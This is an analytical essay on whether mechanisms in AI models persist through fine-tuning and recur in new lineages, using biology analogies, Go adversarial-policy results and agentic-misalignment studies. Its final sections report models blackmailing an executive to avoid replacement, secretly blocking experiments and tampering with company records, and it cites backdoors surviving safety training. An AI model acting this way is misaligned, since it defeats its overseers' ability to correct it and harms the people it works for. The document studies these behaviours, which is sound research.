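Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through all 300 billion tokens of pretraining in the Pythia models, using copies saved along the way. One task was to complete the sentence in which John gives the drink to Mary. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the right name into the answer after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head lost its role of predicting the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday, just as a head in a later layer took it up. Performance stayed stable throughout.

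To check whether the procedure had changed along with the heads, the researchers measured how much each step relied on the step before it. These scores stayed steady once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. So the procedure lasted for hundreds of billions of tokens while some of the heads that carried it out were replaced, much as male development persisted in the rodents without SRY. A forecast about which head performs a given step could therefore fail within a single training run.

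But the models were training on more of the same text, and every batch required the procedure. Further training on different data might not preserve it. Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, and they warn that complex tasks, which more algorithms can solve, may behave differently.

### Abilities and tendencies after post-training

Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the program needed to adapt a model to a task. Post-training raised the score of SmolLM3, a small open model, on mathematics problems from 58.4% to 82.8%, and greatly shortened the program needed to get the best performance. The paper interprets this as evidence that post-training mainly makes what the model learned in pretraining easier to reach. On this view, abilities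 from pretraining survive because post-training relies on them.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether tendencies also survive. They compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights, varying only what the pretraining text contained about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus a small share, about 1%, of model-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. The test presented scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI with a goal such as avoiding shutdown.

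Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, the filtered one 31%, the one with bad examples 51%, and the one with good examples 9%. All four then went through identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the one with good examples 9%, so a difference created in pretraining persisted.

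The tendency created by the bad examples did not survive post-training, after which that model chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they report that other ways of adding such documents did produce lasting harm. Two tendencies from the same source and the same share of the data therefore persisted to different degrees, so no single retention rate would describe this model.

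Models also seem to lose most easily what they learned last. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises earlier findings that as few as ten adversarial examples in fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Yet backdoors, such as a hidden trigger that made a model write insecure code when it saw a 2024 date, survived several kinds of safety training. According to one theory the paper cites, safety training is easily undone because fine-tuning weakens the effect of a small dataset more than that of a large one, so the model drifts back towards what it learned in pretraining. If this is right, mechanisms from pretraining are a safer basis for predictions about descendants than mechanisms from post-training.

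Structure inherited from pretraining may not survive fine-tuning, though. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) followed a pretrained model through 30,000 steps of fine-tuning to control a robot, and scored how much of the semantic structure from pretraining remained in one layer. The score started at 62.74%, dropped sharply, recovered only in part, and declined again late in training. Success on tasks nearly identical to the training tasks rose almost steadily over the same period, while success on altered tasks rose and then fell, much as the score did. The model could solve the training tasks without the inherited structure, so fine-tuning did not select for keeping it.

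Retention may also depend on the subject matter. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine mixtures of pretraining data by how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy, before and after fine-tuning. In models with 240 million weights, mixtures that did well before fine-tuning tended to do well afterwards on common-sense questions (a correlation of 0.73). On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the order tended to reverse (−0.41). With only nine mixtures, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the reversal could be chance, although models with a billion weights also showed it.

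Evidence about successive generations of models is scarcer. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models' responses with people's. In Alibaba's Qwen family, each generation of pretrained models matched people better than the last, while the gap that post-training opened grew. Inheritance is not needed to explain this recurring gap, because the developer post-trains each generation anew and other companies' models showed the same effect. The result is also about behaviour, so it cannot show whether any mechanism passed from one generation to the next.

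### Entrenchment

The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed that some traits last longer than others because they are more generatively entrenched, meaning that more of the organism's other parts depend on them as it develops. Changing a heavily entrenched part usually disrupts everything built on it, so selection tends to conserve it. This would explain why Levy and Currie expect basic traits to persist.

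Training could have a similar effect. If many later computations use an early feature, changing that feature raises the loss, and gradient descent pushes the feature back. But a mutation typically changes only one part, whereas gradient descent can adjust a part and everything that depends on it in the same step. An entrenched feature can therefore change gradually, as long as the computations that depend on it change too.

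Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, looked for entrenched features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained sparse autoencoders at seven points in pretraining and matched features across those points by the tokens that activate them. About 50 features in each model stayed stable through most of the run. Of these, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger were present after the first 1% of training. By the end of training, they could link 64% of all active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger to these stable features, using a hierarchy in which broad features cover the tokens that activate narrower ones.

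They then switched off whole groups of features and measured how much the loss rose. The smaller model's normal loss was about 2.9 nats.

| Features switched off | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similar place in the hierarchy, not persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The persistent features mattered most in both models, as entrenchment predicts. But in the smaller model, the uncertainty ranges of the top two groups overlap, so only the larger model's results clearly separate the effect of persistence from that of position in the hierarchy.

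The hierarchy is weaker evidence of entrenchment than the loss figures. Stecher and colleagues linked two features if they fired on the same tokens at least twice as often as expected by chance. Entrenchment requires the later feature to depend on the earlier one, but a feature for punctuation and a feature for full stops would overlap in this way even if neither used the other's output.

In another test, the researchers found that the tokens that activate a persistent feature were largely settled early, but the direction in which the feature writes to the rest of the network kept changing. When they put back the early directions, the loss rose by 0.96 and 0.61, at least as much as when they removed the features entirely.

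Early learning can also constrain later learning without preventing it. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, trained four pretrained image networks on a series of tasks. Later changes in the networks' representations tended to follow the directions of the early changes. When networks had different early tasks but identical later training inputs, each favoured the directions of its own early changes. Similarly, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that networks more strongly represent features they learned earlier.

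These results make entrenchment plausible in networks, although none of them tests whether the features the rest of the network depends on most are the ones that survive fine-tuning. They also limit its use in prediction, because entrenchment would raise e^(−rt) for descendants but not p for a new lineage. If what becomes entrenched depends on the order of learning, a network that learns in a different order may build on different features.

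### The objection from new lineages

The main objection to the argument is that it cannot apply to the systems for which we most need predictions. A new lineage inherits no weights from today's models, so the premise that a channel links the two seems to fail.

One reply is that few systems are new in every channel, because developers can start from random weights and still use other people's recipes and model-written text. Tice and colleagues, for example, pretrained their models on a public collection of web text and used conversations that another group had assembled for OLMo 3. Six existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the added documents, which came to about 11 billion tokens. For the ordinary version, the researchers reused a pretrained model from an earlier project.

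The reply saves the premise that a channel exists, but makes it harder to defend the premise that the channel carries the mechanism. A recipe carries no learned mechanism at all. Model-written text can carry one, at least in principle, and we can add this to the formula by letting c be the probability that the channel carries it:

p + (1 − p) · c · e^(−rt)

For copied weights, c is 1. If c were 0.1 for a particular mixture of training text, the quirk with p = 0.05 would appear in the new system with a probability of about 0.13, compared with 0.81 in a fine-tuned descendant. For hidden traits, 0.1 may be too high, since Tang and colleagues found only weak transfer between separately trained Pythia models even when the teacher had written all of the fine-tuning data.

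Models learn a behaviour much better from text that displays it openly, as the documents about well-behaved AI systems did. But those documents described conduct that the researchers had requested, which didn't have to match how GPT-5 Mini or Gemini would behave, and the new model had to develop its own mechanism for it. It may therefore be reasonable to predict that a new system will behave like its sources even when there is no good reason to expect it to share their mechanisms.

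The link would be stronger for a system pretrained mostly on the output of one existing model. Such a system could still count as a new lineage, since it would contain none of the older model's weights, but c might be far higher than for a system whose web training data included only a little model-written text. An outsider would need to know how much of the training text each earlier model wrote to estimate c.

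## The argument from common selection pressure to future systems

A new lineage may receive nothing from today's models that could carry a mechanism, so any prediction about it needs a reason that does not depend on ancestry. Common selection pressure offers one. If today's models each developed a mechanism because of how they trained, a system that trains the same way will probably develop it too, whoever builds it. This argument has four premises:

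1. Today's models acquired the mechanism separately, because they trained under certain conditions C.
2. The future system will train under C.
3. No other solution will be easier for that system to reach.
4. The prediction describes the mechanism at the level of detail on which today's models agree.

Fu and colleagues' work on numbers could support such a prediction. Three architectures learned from ordinary text to separate numbers by their last digit, so a future system that trains on such text with three-digit number tokens should separate them too. But the plain LSTM failed on the same text, so the prediction's conditions have to include the architecture as well as the data and tokeniser.

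### Changes in the training conditions

Researchers can't easily be sure that a future system will train under C, because C includes every condition that made the mechanism likely, and they may not know them all. A drug trial shows how much harm overlooking a condition can do. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes TGN1412, an antibody that activates T cells, a kind of white blood cell, through a receptor on their surface. The outer part of this receptor is identical in humans and the monkeys used to test the drug. The monkeys tolerated it, but six volunteers who received one five-hundredth of the monkeys' safe dose had a catastrophic immune reaction. One suggested explanation is that the cells that drove the reaction have the receptor in humans but not in monkeys. If so, the researchers had checked that the receptor matched but missed a more important difference in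 which cells carry it.

Scale will almost certainly change, since developers keep building larger models and training them on more data. Dittrich and Kinne's comparison of code lengths shows how this could mislead a forecaster. Suppose a network learning to recognize ferries needs 1,000 more bits to learn their shape than to learn to look for a quay, but looking for a quay takes 50 extra bits for each setting where it fails. Looking for a quay then gives the shorter code if it fails in fewer than 20 settings. Ten networks that each met 15 such settings in training might all independently learn to look for a quay for this reason. A larger system that met 30 would do better to learn the shape, so a forecast based on the ten networks' agreement would be wrong.

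A forecaster can reduce this risk by checking whether a mechanism becomes more or less common as models grow. A mechanism that appears in 6 of 10 small models and 9 of 10 large ones is more likely to appear in a still larger system than one that appears in all 10 small models and 7 of 10 large ones, even though the second is more common overall.

The training objective may change too. Today's language models start by learning to predict text, but a future system might train mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions. Some properties would probably survive this change better than others. When Shi and colleagues compared two objectives, nearest neighbours carried over from one to the other but distances did not.

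If a future system first learns to predict text and then goes through a long stage of reinforcement learning, common selection pressure supports a prediction only about which mechanisms it will have after the first stage. The forecaster also needs to estimate how likely a mechanism is to survive the second stage, even if the system doesn't descend from an earlier model.

### Easier solutions

Two lineages can face the same problem and solve it differently because different solutions are available to them. As Currie explains in *Comparative Thinking in Biology*, cats kill by clamping their jaws around the prey's throat, and a gap between their front teeth and molars leaves room for the windpipe. Marsupial predators evolved dog-like skulls at least four times, but no known marsupial has evolved a cat-like one. Marsupial molars come through at a single point on each side of the jaw, which may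 limit how far the teeth can specialise. Newborn marsupials also need a strong jaw to grip with as they climb to the mother's pouch, and this may leave less room for later change. Someone who knew only that placental predators had evolved cat-like skulls might wrongly have expected marsupials to do the same.

Architecture can also steer which solution a network learns, as the kind of attention did with the Clock and Pizza algorithms. A system that can call a calculator is under less pressure during training to do arithmetic internally. Contravariance theory gives some reason to expect few solutions to a hard task, but a new recipe can still change which of them training finds first. This complicates the argument, because what makes a lineage new is often its recipe.

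### The level of description

Whether two things match depends on how broadly we describe them, which Currie calls the grain problem. Currie's example comes from the palaeontologist George McGhee, who counts carrion beetles and hyenas as a case of convergence because both eat corpses. But they feed in different ways and may affect their surroundings differently, so the category "carrion eater" may not matter in ecology. If researchers can choose the category after seeing the animals, they can find as much convergence as they like.

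A related difficulty is that convergent similarities tend to be shallow. Currie quotes the philosopher Paul Griffiths: "The deeper you dig the more things diverge". Natural selection acts on what a trait does, and different structures can do the same thing.

A broader description makes a forecast safer but less informative. *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (Powell and Mariscal, 2015) illustrates this with body temperature. The prediction that organisms will find ways to keep a workable internal temperature is very safe, but so vague that almost any kind of body could fulfil it.

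A forecast should therefore use the most detailed description on which separate lineages agree. For induction, this is the sequence of steps that Mamba shares with transformers. Forecasting induction heads in a new lineage also requires knowing that its design includes attention. The forecaster should write the description down before anyone examines the new system, because it is easy to find some level of description at which two systems match.

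### Convergence as a natural experiment

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were rerun from an early point, it would turn out radically differently. Biologists who disagree often cite convergent evolution, because separate lineages evolving similar traits looks like a rerun with the same result. *Convergence as Evidence* (Currie 2013) argues that convergences are central to confirming hypotheses about adaptation. In a later book, Currie divides the inference into two steps. Researchers first study separate lineages in which a trait occurs in a particular environment, and use them to support a model of why that environment favours the trait. They then apply the model to another lineage in the same kind of environment. The inference depends on the model as well as on the number of cases.

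Powell and Mariscal accept that convergences can serve as natural experiments, but only when the cases are isolated in the respects that matter. Lizards of the genus *Anolis* have repeatedly evolved the same body forms on separate Caribbean islands, and some authors treat this as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal object that the lizards all started with very similar developmental machinery, so the repetition may only reflect what this kind of lizard easily evolves into, which Gould could accept. Similarly, if ten transformers with the same tokeniser and similar web text develop the same mechanism, this may only reflect what that kind of system easily develops.

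Two cases can share inherited machinery and still count as independent. Camera-type eyes, which focus light through a lens as ours do, evolved in vertebrates, molluscs and other distantly related groups. Many animals inherited a gene called Pax-6, which triggers eye development, from a common ancestor. But Powell and Mariscal do not think this undermines the independence of complex eyes, because the gene does not cause the particular features that make the eyes alike. Shared parts of a training recipe can be judged the same way, by whether they explain the particular similarity. A shared optimiser may not explain why two networks separate numbers by last digit, but a shared tokeniser with three-digit tokens is part of the explanation.

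Powell and Mariscal also complain that lists of convergences mix strong cases with weak ones. Insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times, but this could happen only where there are ants. Vessels for transporting water evolved far fewer times, yet the physics behind them would apply anywhere. They hold that a regularity extends only as far as its most limiting condition allows. A mechanism that depends on decimal notation should therefore recur in almost any system that reads human text, while one that depends on a particular company's tokeniser should recur only where developers use that tokeniser or a similar one.

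*The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation* raises the more basic concern that evolutionary history constrains selection so strongly that an explanation may not carry over from one lineage to another. One proposed remedy is to compare only close relatives, which have similar constraints. This does not help with a new lineage that is not closely related to today's models. Another remedy is to combine the comparison with other evidence. AI researchers can do this far more easily than biologists, because they can train new networks and change the supposed cause.

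Researchers also have to count the cases where similar systems did not develop the same mechanism. Powell and Mariscal acknowledge the worry that similar starting conditions have often led to different outcomes. A list of mechanisms found in every model examined leaves out those that appeared in half of them, so it would make any new mechanism look more predictable than it is.

### Counting independent cases

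The number of models that share a mechanism is usually larger than the number of independent cases. In the late 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented figures on marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent, since some might have inherited their customs from a common source or borrowed them from neighbours. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Similarly, an AI model can inherit a mechanism when a developer fine-tunes it from an existing model, or acquire one by being trained on another model's outputs.

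The biologist Joseph Felsenstein described the equivalent problem for species in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985). He imagined 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. If one group has large bodies and large brains and the other has small bodies and small brains, a graph of all 40 shows a strong relationship between the two traits. But each trait may have changed only once, when the groups separated, so the graph contains little more than one independent comparison. Felsenstein proposed using the differences between neighbouring branches of the family tree, because changes that occur after two branches separate are independent. His method needs a known tree and a model of how the traits change.

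Suppose twenty AI models fine-tuned from a base model trained on computer code have a mechanism, and twenty fine-tuned from a base model trained without code lack it. These forty models provide only one comparison, between two base models that may also differ in many other ways. A better design would pretrain several pairs of models, one model in each pair with code and the other without, and count each pair once.

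Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much the count matters. If we start by treating every value of the base rate p as equally likely, and then observe a mechanism in s of n independent cases, the probability that the next case has it is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten separately trained lineages all have the mechanism, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12, or about 0.92, that a new lineage will have it too. If the ten models are copies of one lineage, they count as a single success, and the probability for a new lineage is 2/3. An eleventh copy would almost certainly have the mechanism, because it would inherit it.

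Before any evidence, Laplace's rule gives a mechanism an even chance of appearing, which is higher than most people would give an unusual one.

Models can also be partly independent, as when different companies train on overlapping web text. *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution* (2012) defends a graded distinction in biology between convergence and parallelism, in which lineages evolve the same trait from shared developmental machinery. A standard formula from statistics expresses such degrees as a number. If every pair among n models has a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent cases is

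n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This follows from the variance of an average. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of measurements has the same positive correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the same as for an average of fewer independent measurements.

In a second example, twenty models correlated at 0.6 count as 20/12.4, or about 1.6 cases. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number of cases cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 1.7 here. One model unrelated to these twenty would add a whole case, far more than a thousand more of the same kind could add.

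ρ is hard to estimate. It should measure how strongly the mechanism's presence in one model correlates with its presence in another, beyond what C explains. Correlations between models' wrong answers are easier to obtain, but they measure behaviour, not mechanisms, and misleading questions inflate them. Estimating ρ properly would require several lineages that differ in what they share, and there may not be enough of them.

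The count also depends on which system we want to predict. Five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds are five cases if we want to predict a sixth GPT-2, and Laplace's rule gives 6/7. They are closer to one case if we want to predict a new architecture, because all five had the same recipe.

Varied cases are more useful for this reason, and even exceptions can help. Feeding cholesterol to rabbits and many other species damaged their arteries, which suggested that the effect did not depend on any one animal's body. Rats and dogs were among the exceptions. Compactin, the first statin, also barely lowered cholesterol in rats. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* recounts how the biochemist Akira Endo and his collaborators found that the rat's liver responds by making more of the enzyme that the drug blocks, which cancels the effect. They could then expect the drug to work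 in species without this response, and it did work in dogs and monkeys. The LSTM that failed to separate numbers was similarly useful, because adding residual connections partly repaired it and so revealed one of the conditions.

### A shared weakness in Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go are an unusually good test of the argument. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The strongest programs learn mainly by self-play, which means playing many games against themselves and training on the results. Most follow the design of Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves.

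Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than any human, though it lost to human amateurs. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

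The same adversary had never played other programs, and its search assumed that the opponent would move like KataGo, but it still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are high for a player that amateurs can beat, but much lower than its 97% against KataGo. People were better at adapting the method to other programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. Other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

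All of these programs probably used convolutional networks, which process the board through small overlapping patches. KataGo's developer suggested that such networks learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for large rings. To test this, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that uses attention instead of convolution. It learned only from games against itself, so it inherited no weights or games from the older programs. With a large search at every move, it reached roughly the level of top professionals, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman.

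The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the new program. After further training against that program, it won 78%, even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. Its method still involved a ring, but it tended to leave small groups inside the ring and little open space on the board. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about these experiments, thought the new attack looked distinctly different, so the original one might have depended partly on convolutions. The evidence therefore supports predicting that a new program of this type will have some weakness involving rings, but not that the same sequence of play will beat it.

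The finding is about behaviour, and the programs might misjudge rings for different internal reasons. Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo and found a few channels in one layer that reacted differently to a ring and to an almost identical position without one. This evidence is from KataGo alone, so it cannot show that the transformer fails through the same steps.

### Whether the task or the recipe explains it

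Training must have favoured a way of judging groups that usually works, without putting enough pressure on the program to correct the cases where that method fails. It cannot have favoured the weakness itself, because losing to an amateurish opponent lowers a program's results. The weakness could come from the game, self-play, or something common to deep neural networks.

Human amateurs easily learn to recognise the threat, so the game alone does not make the error inevitable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only faces an opponent of equal strength and identical judgement may never meet a well-built ring attack, so it can settle on a poor rule without losing games because of it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training explores only a small part of the game.

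Work on other games makes this plausible. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) tested card games in which players sometimes had to navigate a grid before they could make a move. Policies trained by ordinary self-play became easy to exploit as this navigation got harder, but starting some games from more informative positions kept exploitability lower. The starting positions made no real difference in the plain versions of the games. The result is only suggestive because players in these games, unlike in Go, cannot see all the information.

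However, extra practice has not fixed the problem in KataGo. Since December 2022, its developer has started a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions with ring attacks. The updated program resisted the original adversary, but in 2024 a new adversary won 56% of games against it with another kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues then trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker. The final defender beat the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. The new attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched 4,096.

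These results leave the self-play explanation open. The defender still learned mostly from games against itself, and training against one attacker at a time may offer too little variety. The results are also consistent with neural networks having trouble learning the general idea of a ring. Tseng and colleagues mention another group's hybrid of the two architectures, which was more robust but still misjudged ring positions. It learned from recorded games instead of self-play, which seems to be evidence against the self-play explanation. But some of those games came from convolutional programs, so the hybrid may have inherited a blind spot from them.

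The number of cases depends on the explanation. The transformer and the six older programs on the project's website all share the weakness. If these seven programs were independent cases, Laplace's rule would give a probability of 8/9 that the next program trained by self-play has it too. For a strong program trained in some other way, the seven are closer to one case, so the rule gives at most 2/3, and human players are evidence that the true probability may be lower.

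Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest methods that train against a varied population of opponents. Training a strong program that way and then attacking it with a new adversary would help separate the explanations, but nobody seems to have published such a test. According to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, August 2026), the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. He described no controlled games, and the report does not mention rings.

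### Knowing the conditions in advance

Because developers choose the training conditions in advance, selection pressure offers a partial way out of the extrapolator's circle. Researchers can experiment on existing lineages to find out which conditions produce a mechanism. They can then compare those conditions with the developers' plan for a new system, without knowing anything about the new system's internals.

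Some circularity remains, because the experiments can identify only conditions that someone thought to vary. If a new recipe contains something that no earlier model had, as the copy-paste models did, the experiments may provide no evidence about it.

Developers can narrow this gap by first training a small version of the new system, so that they forecast across a difference in scale but not in recipe. The small version also makes it practical to follow Daniel Steel's advice to compare the stages most likely to differ. For induction, a researcher could check whether each position in the small model carries information about the token before it, which the later matching step requires. Its absence would be early evidence against the forecast, though the larger system might still find another way to copy.

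Outsiders are in a weaker position because companies often keep their training data and recipes secret and may change their plans partway through a run. An observer who knows only that a company is building a large language model is mostly guessing whether condition C holds.

### What each argument supports

Ancestry and selection pressure support different predictions, and we can use the retention formula to compare them. The table again assumes that e^(−rt) is 0.8. The mechanism has a base rate of 0.9 under today's conditions, and the last column gives the results if the pressure changes so that the base rate falls to 0.1.

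| Future system | Same pressure (p = 0.9) | Changed pressure (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Descendant of a model with the mechanism | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| New lineage | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Either argument alone would support the prediction that a descendant under the same selection pressure will have the mechanism. If the pressure changes, the prediction for the descendant depends almost entirely on ancestry, while the prediction for a new lineage under the same pressure depends entirely on selection. Neither argument gives a reason to expect the mechanism in a new lineage under a different pressure.

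The figure of 0.82 suits a case where the new training merely stops rewarding the mechanism, as it might for a skill the model no longer needs. If the new conditions work against the mechanism, further training would remove it more often, and 0.82 would be too high. If e^(−rt) fell to 0.3, for example, the descendant's probability would be 0.37.

An outsider may not know which column applies. If both are equally likely, the probability is 0.90 for the descendant and 0.50 for the new lineage. Learning the training conditions could therefore move the forecast by 0.4 in either direction for the new lineage, but by only 0.08 for the descendant.

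## Harmful behaviour found in models from several developers

Like the Go programs, language models from different developers have shown the same faults when researchers looked for them. Some of these faults are harmful, such as blackmail in simulated companies. Safety researchers want to know whether systems from new lineages will have them too, which depends on why today's models share them.

The models may all have learned the behaviour from the same human writing about AI, including stories in which a computer refuses to be switched off. Some may have inherited it from text that other models wrote, perhaps with no visible sign of it in the text, as in subliminal learning. Or each may have developed it separately because its training rewarded the pursuit of goals. As with web crawls, shared human text can count as an inheritance or as a common environment.

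The test can also cause the agreement between models. Suppose a survey asks people what they would do about a noisy neighbour, and the only answers are "shout" and "call the police". Nobody will come across as patient, because the survey has no patient answer. Similarly, a test that offers few options can produce the same behaviour in models that have little in common.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

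In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models for Anthropic. Each model had access to a fictional company's emails and could act without supervision. In one scenario, the model learned that the company planned to replace it and that an executive was having an affair. iAfrica, a news site, lists blackmail rates of 96% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek R1. VentureBeat gives a range of 65% to 96% for leading models.

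According to Fortune (2025), the researchers concluded that such consistency across developers pointed to a fundamental risk from autonomous language models rather than a quirk of one company's approach. This is an argument from convergence. But the researchers also said they had deliberately limited the models' options and forced them to choose between failure and harm, so the test set-up explains at least some of the agreement.

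In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Anthropic's own models. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether the behaviour was a side effect of training for other skills, or whether a gap in safety training had left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the gap was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act.

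They have three pieces of evidence:

- In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that a model playing another AI relied more on its general expectations of how AIs behave.
- Further training on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a larger experiment, the researchers combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.
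- These gains survived later reinforcement learning. Misconduct also fell during reinforcement learning in a comparison model that had not seen the documents, which would be surprising if the rewards had been encouraging it.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning did not cause the blackmail in these Claude models. The evidence that stories about AI caused it is weaker, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin does for headaches. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* nonetheless quotes Anthropic as saying it believes the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

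Removing such text before pretraining is a more direct test. Tice and colleagues did this for one of the four models described earlier, using a filter that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. On a second set of scenarios, for which they had written no documents, the ordinary model and the model with bad examples each chose the harmful action 40% of the time, the filtered model 22%, and the model with good examples 6%. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked almost as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the model that saw them late chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw them throughout.

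Text about AI therefore affects a model's answers about how an AI would act. However, the filter removed most discussion of AI, so the experiment cannot show that stories about evil machines caused the harmful answers. A model that chose between the two answers without regard to their content would pick the harmful one half the time, which is not far from the ordinary model's 40%. The experiment shows that the right text can make a model less likely to choose the harmful answer, but it is less clear that ordinary web text makes a model prefer that answer. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind and did no reinforcement learning.

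None of these studies tested whether models inherited the behaviour from other models' outputs. Researchers could test this by pretraining a model only on text from before chatbots became common, which would remove nearly all model-written text but keep decades of robot stories.

### Later tests of the same kind

The high rates of 2025 have since fallen. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this evaluation, partly because it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from Sonnet 4.5's training scenarios, the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

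They also compared kinds of training by the average result on three tests. Training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set 28 times its size that resembled the tests. Because the advice conversations are less like the tests, their effect is more likely to extend to untested situations.

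Other developers' models may have changed as well. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a rerun of two of the 2025 scenarios on models from several companies. All the models refused to pass confidential files to a competitor, and most answers in the blackmail scenario were refusals, some of them cut off by a length limit. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios. Recent web pages used to train a new lineage may describe the original scenarios, so a refusal in those scenarios would be weak evidence of how the lineage would behave in others.

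In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios for models from six developers. In one, the model worked on an AI research project and objected to the planned experiment. In another, it worked for a company founder who was hiding a payment from investors. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended in each kind of misconduct. "Intervention" means the model changed or blocked the experiment without permission.

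| Model | Secret intervention | Disclosed intervention | Tampered with company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 1 | 10 | 17 |

The models behave much less alike here than in 2025, and even the two Google models differ. Grok intervened least and was among the most willing to alter records, and a strong tendency to do what the user asks would explain both. The researchers warn against ranking the models because they tested and refined the scenarios on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro for the research project. A low score may only mean that nobody has found a version of the scenario that would make that model misbehave.

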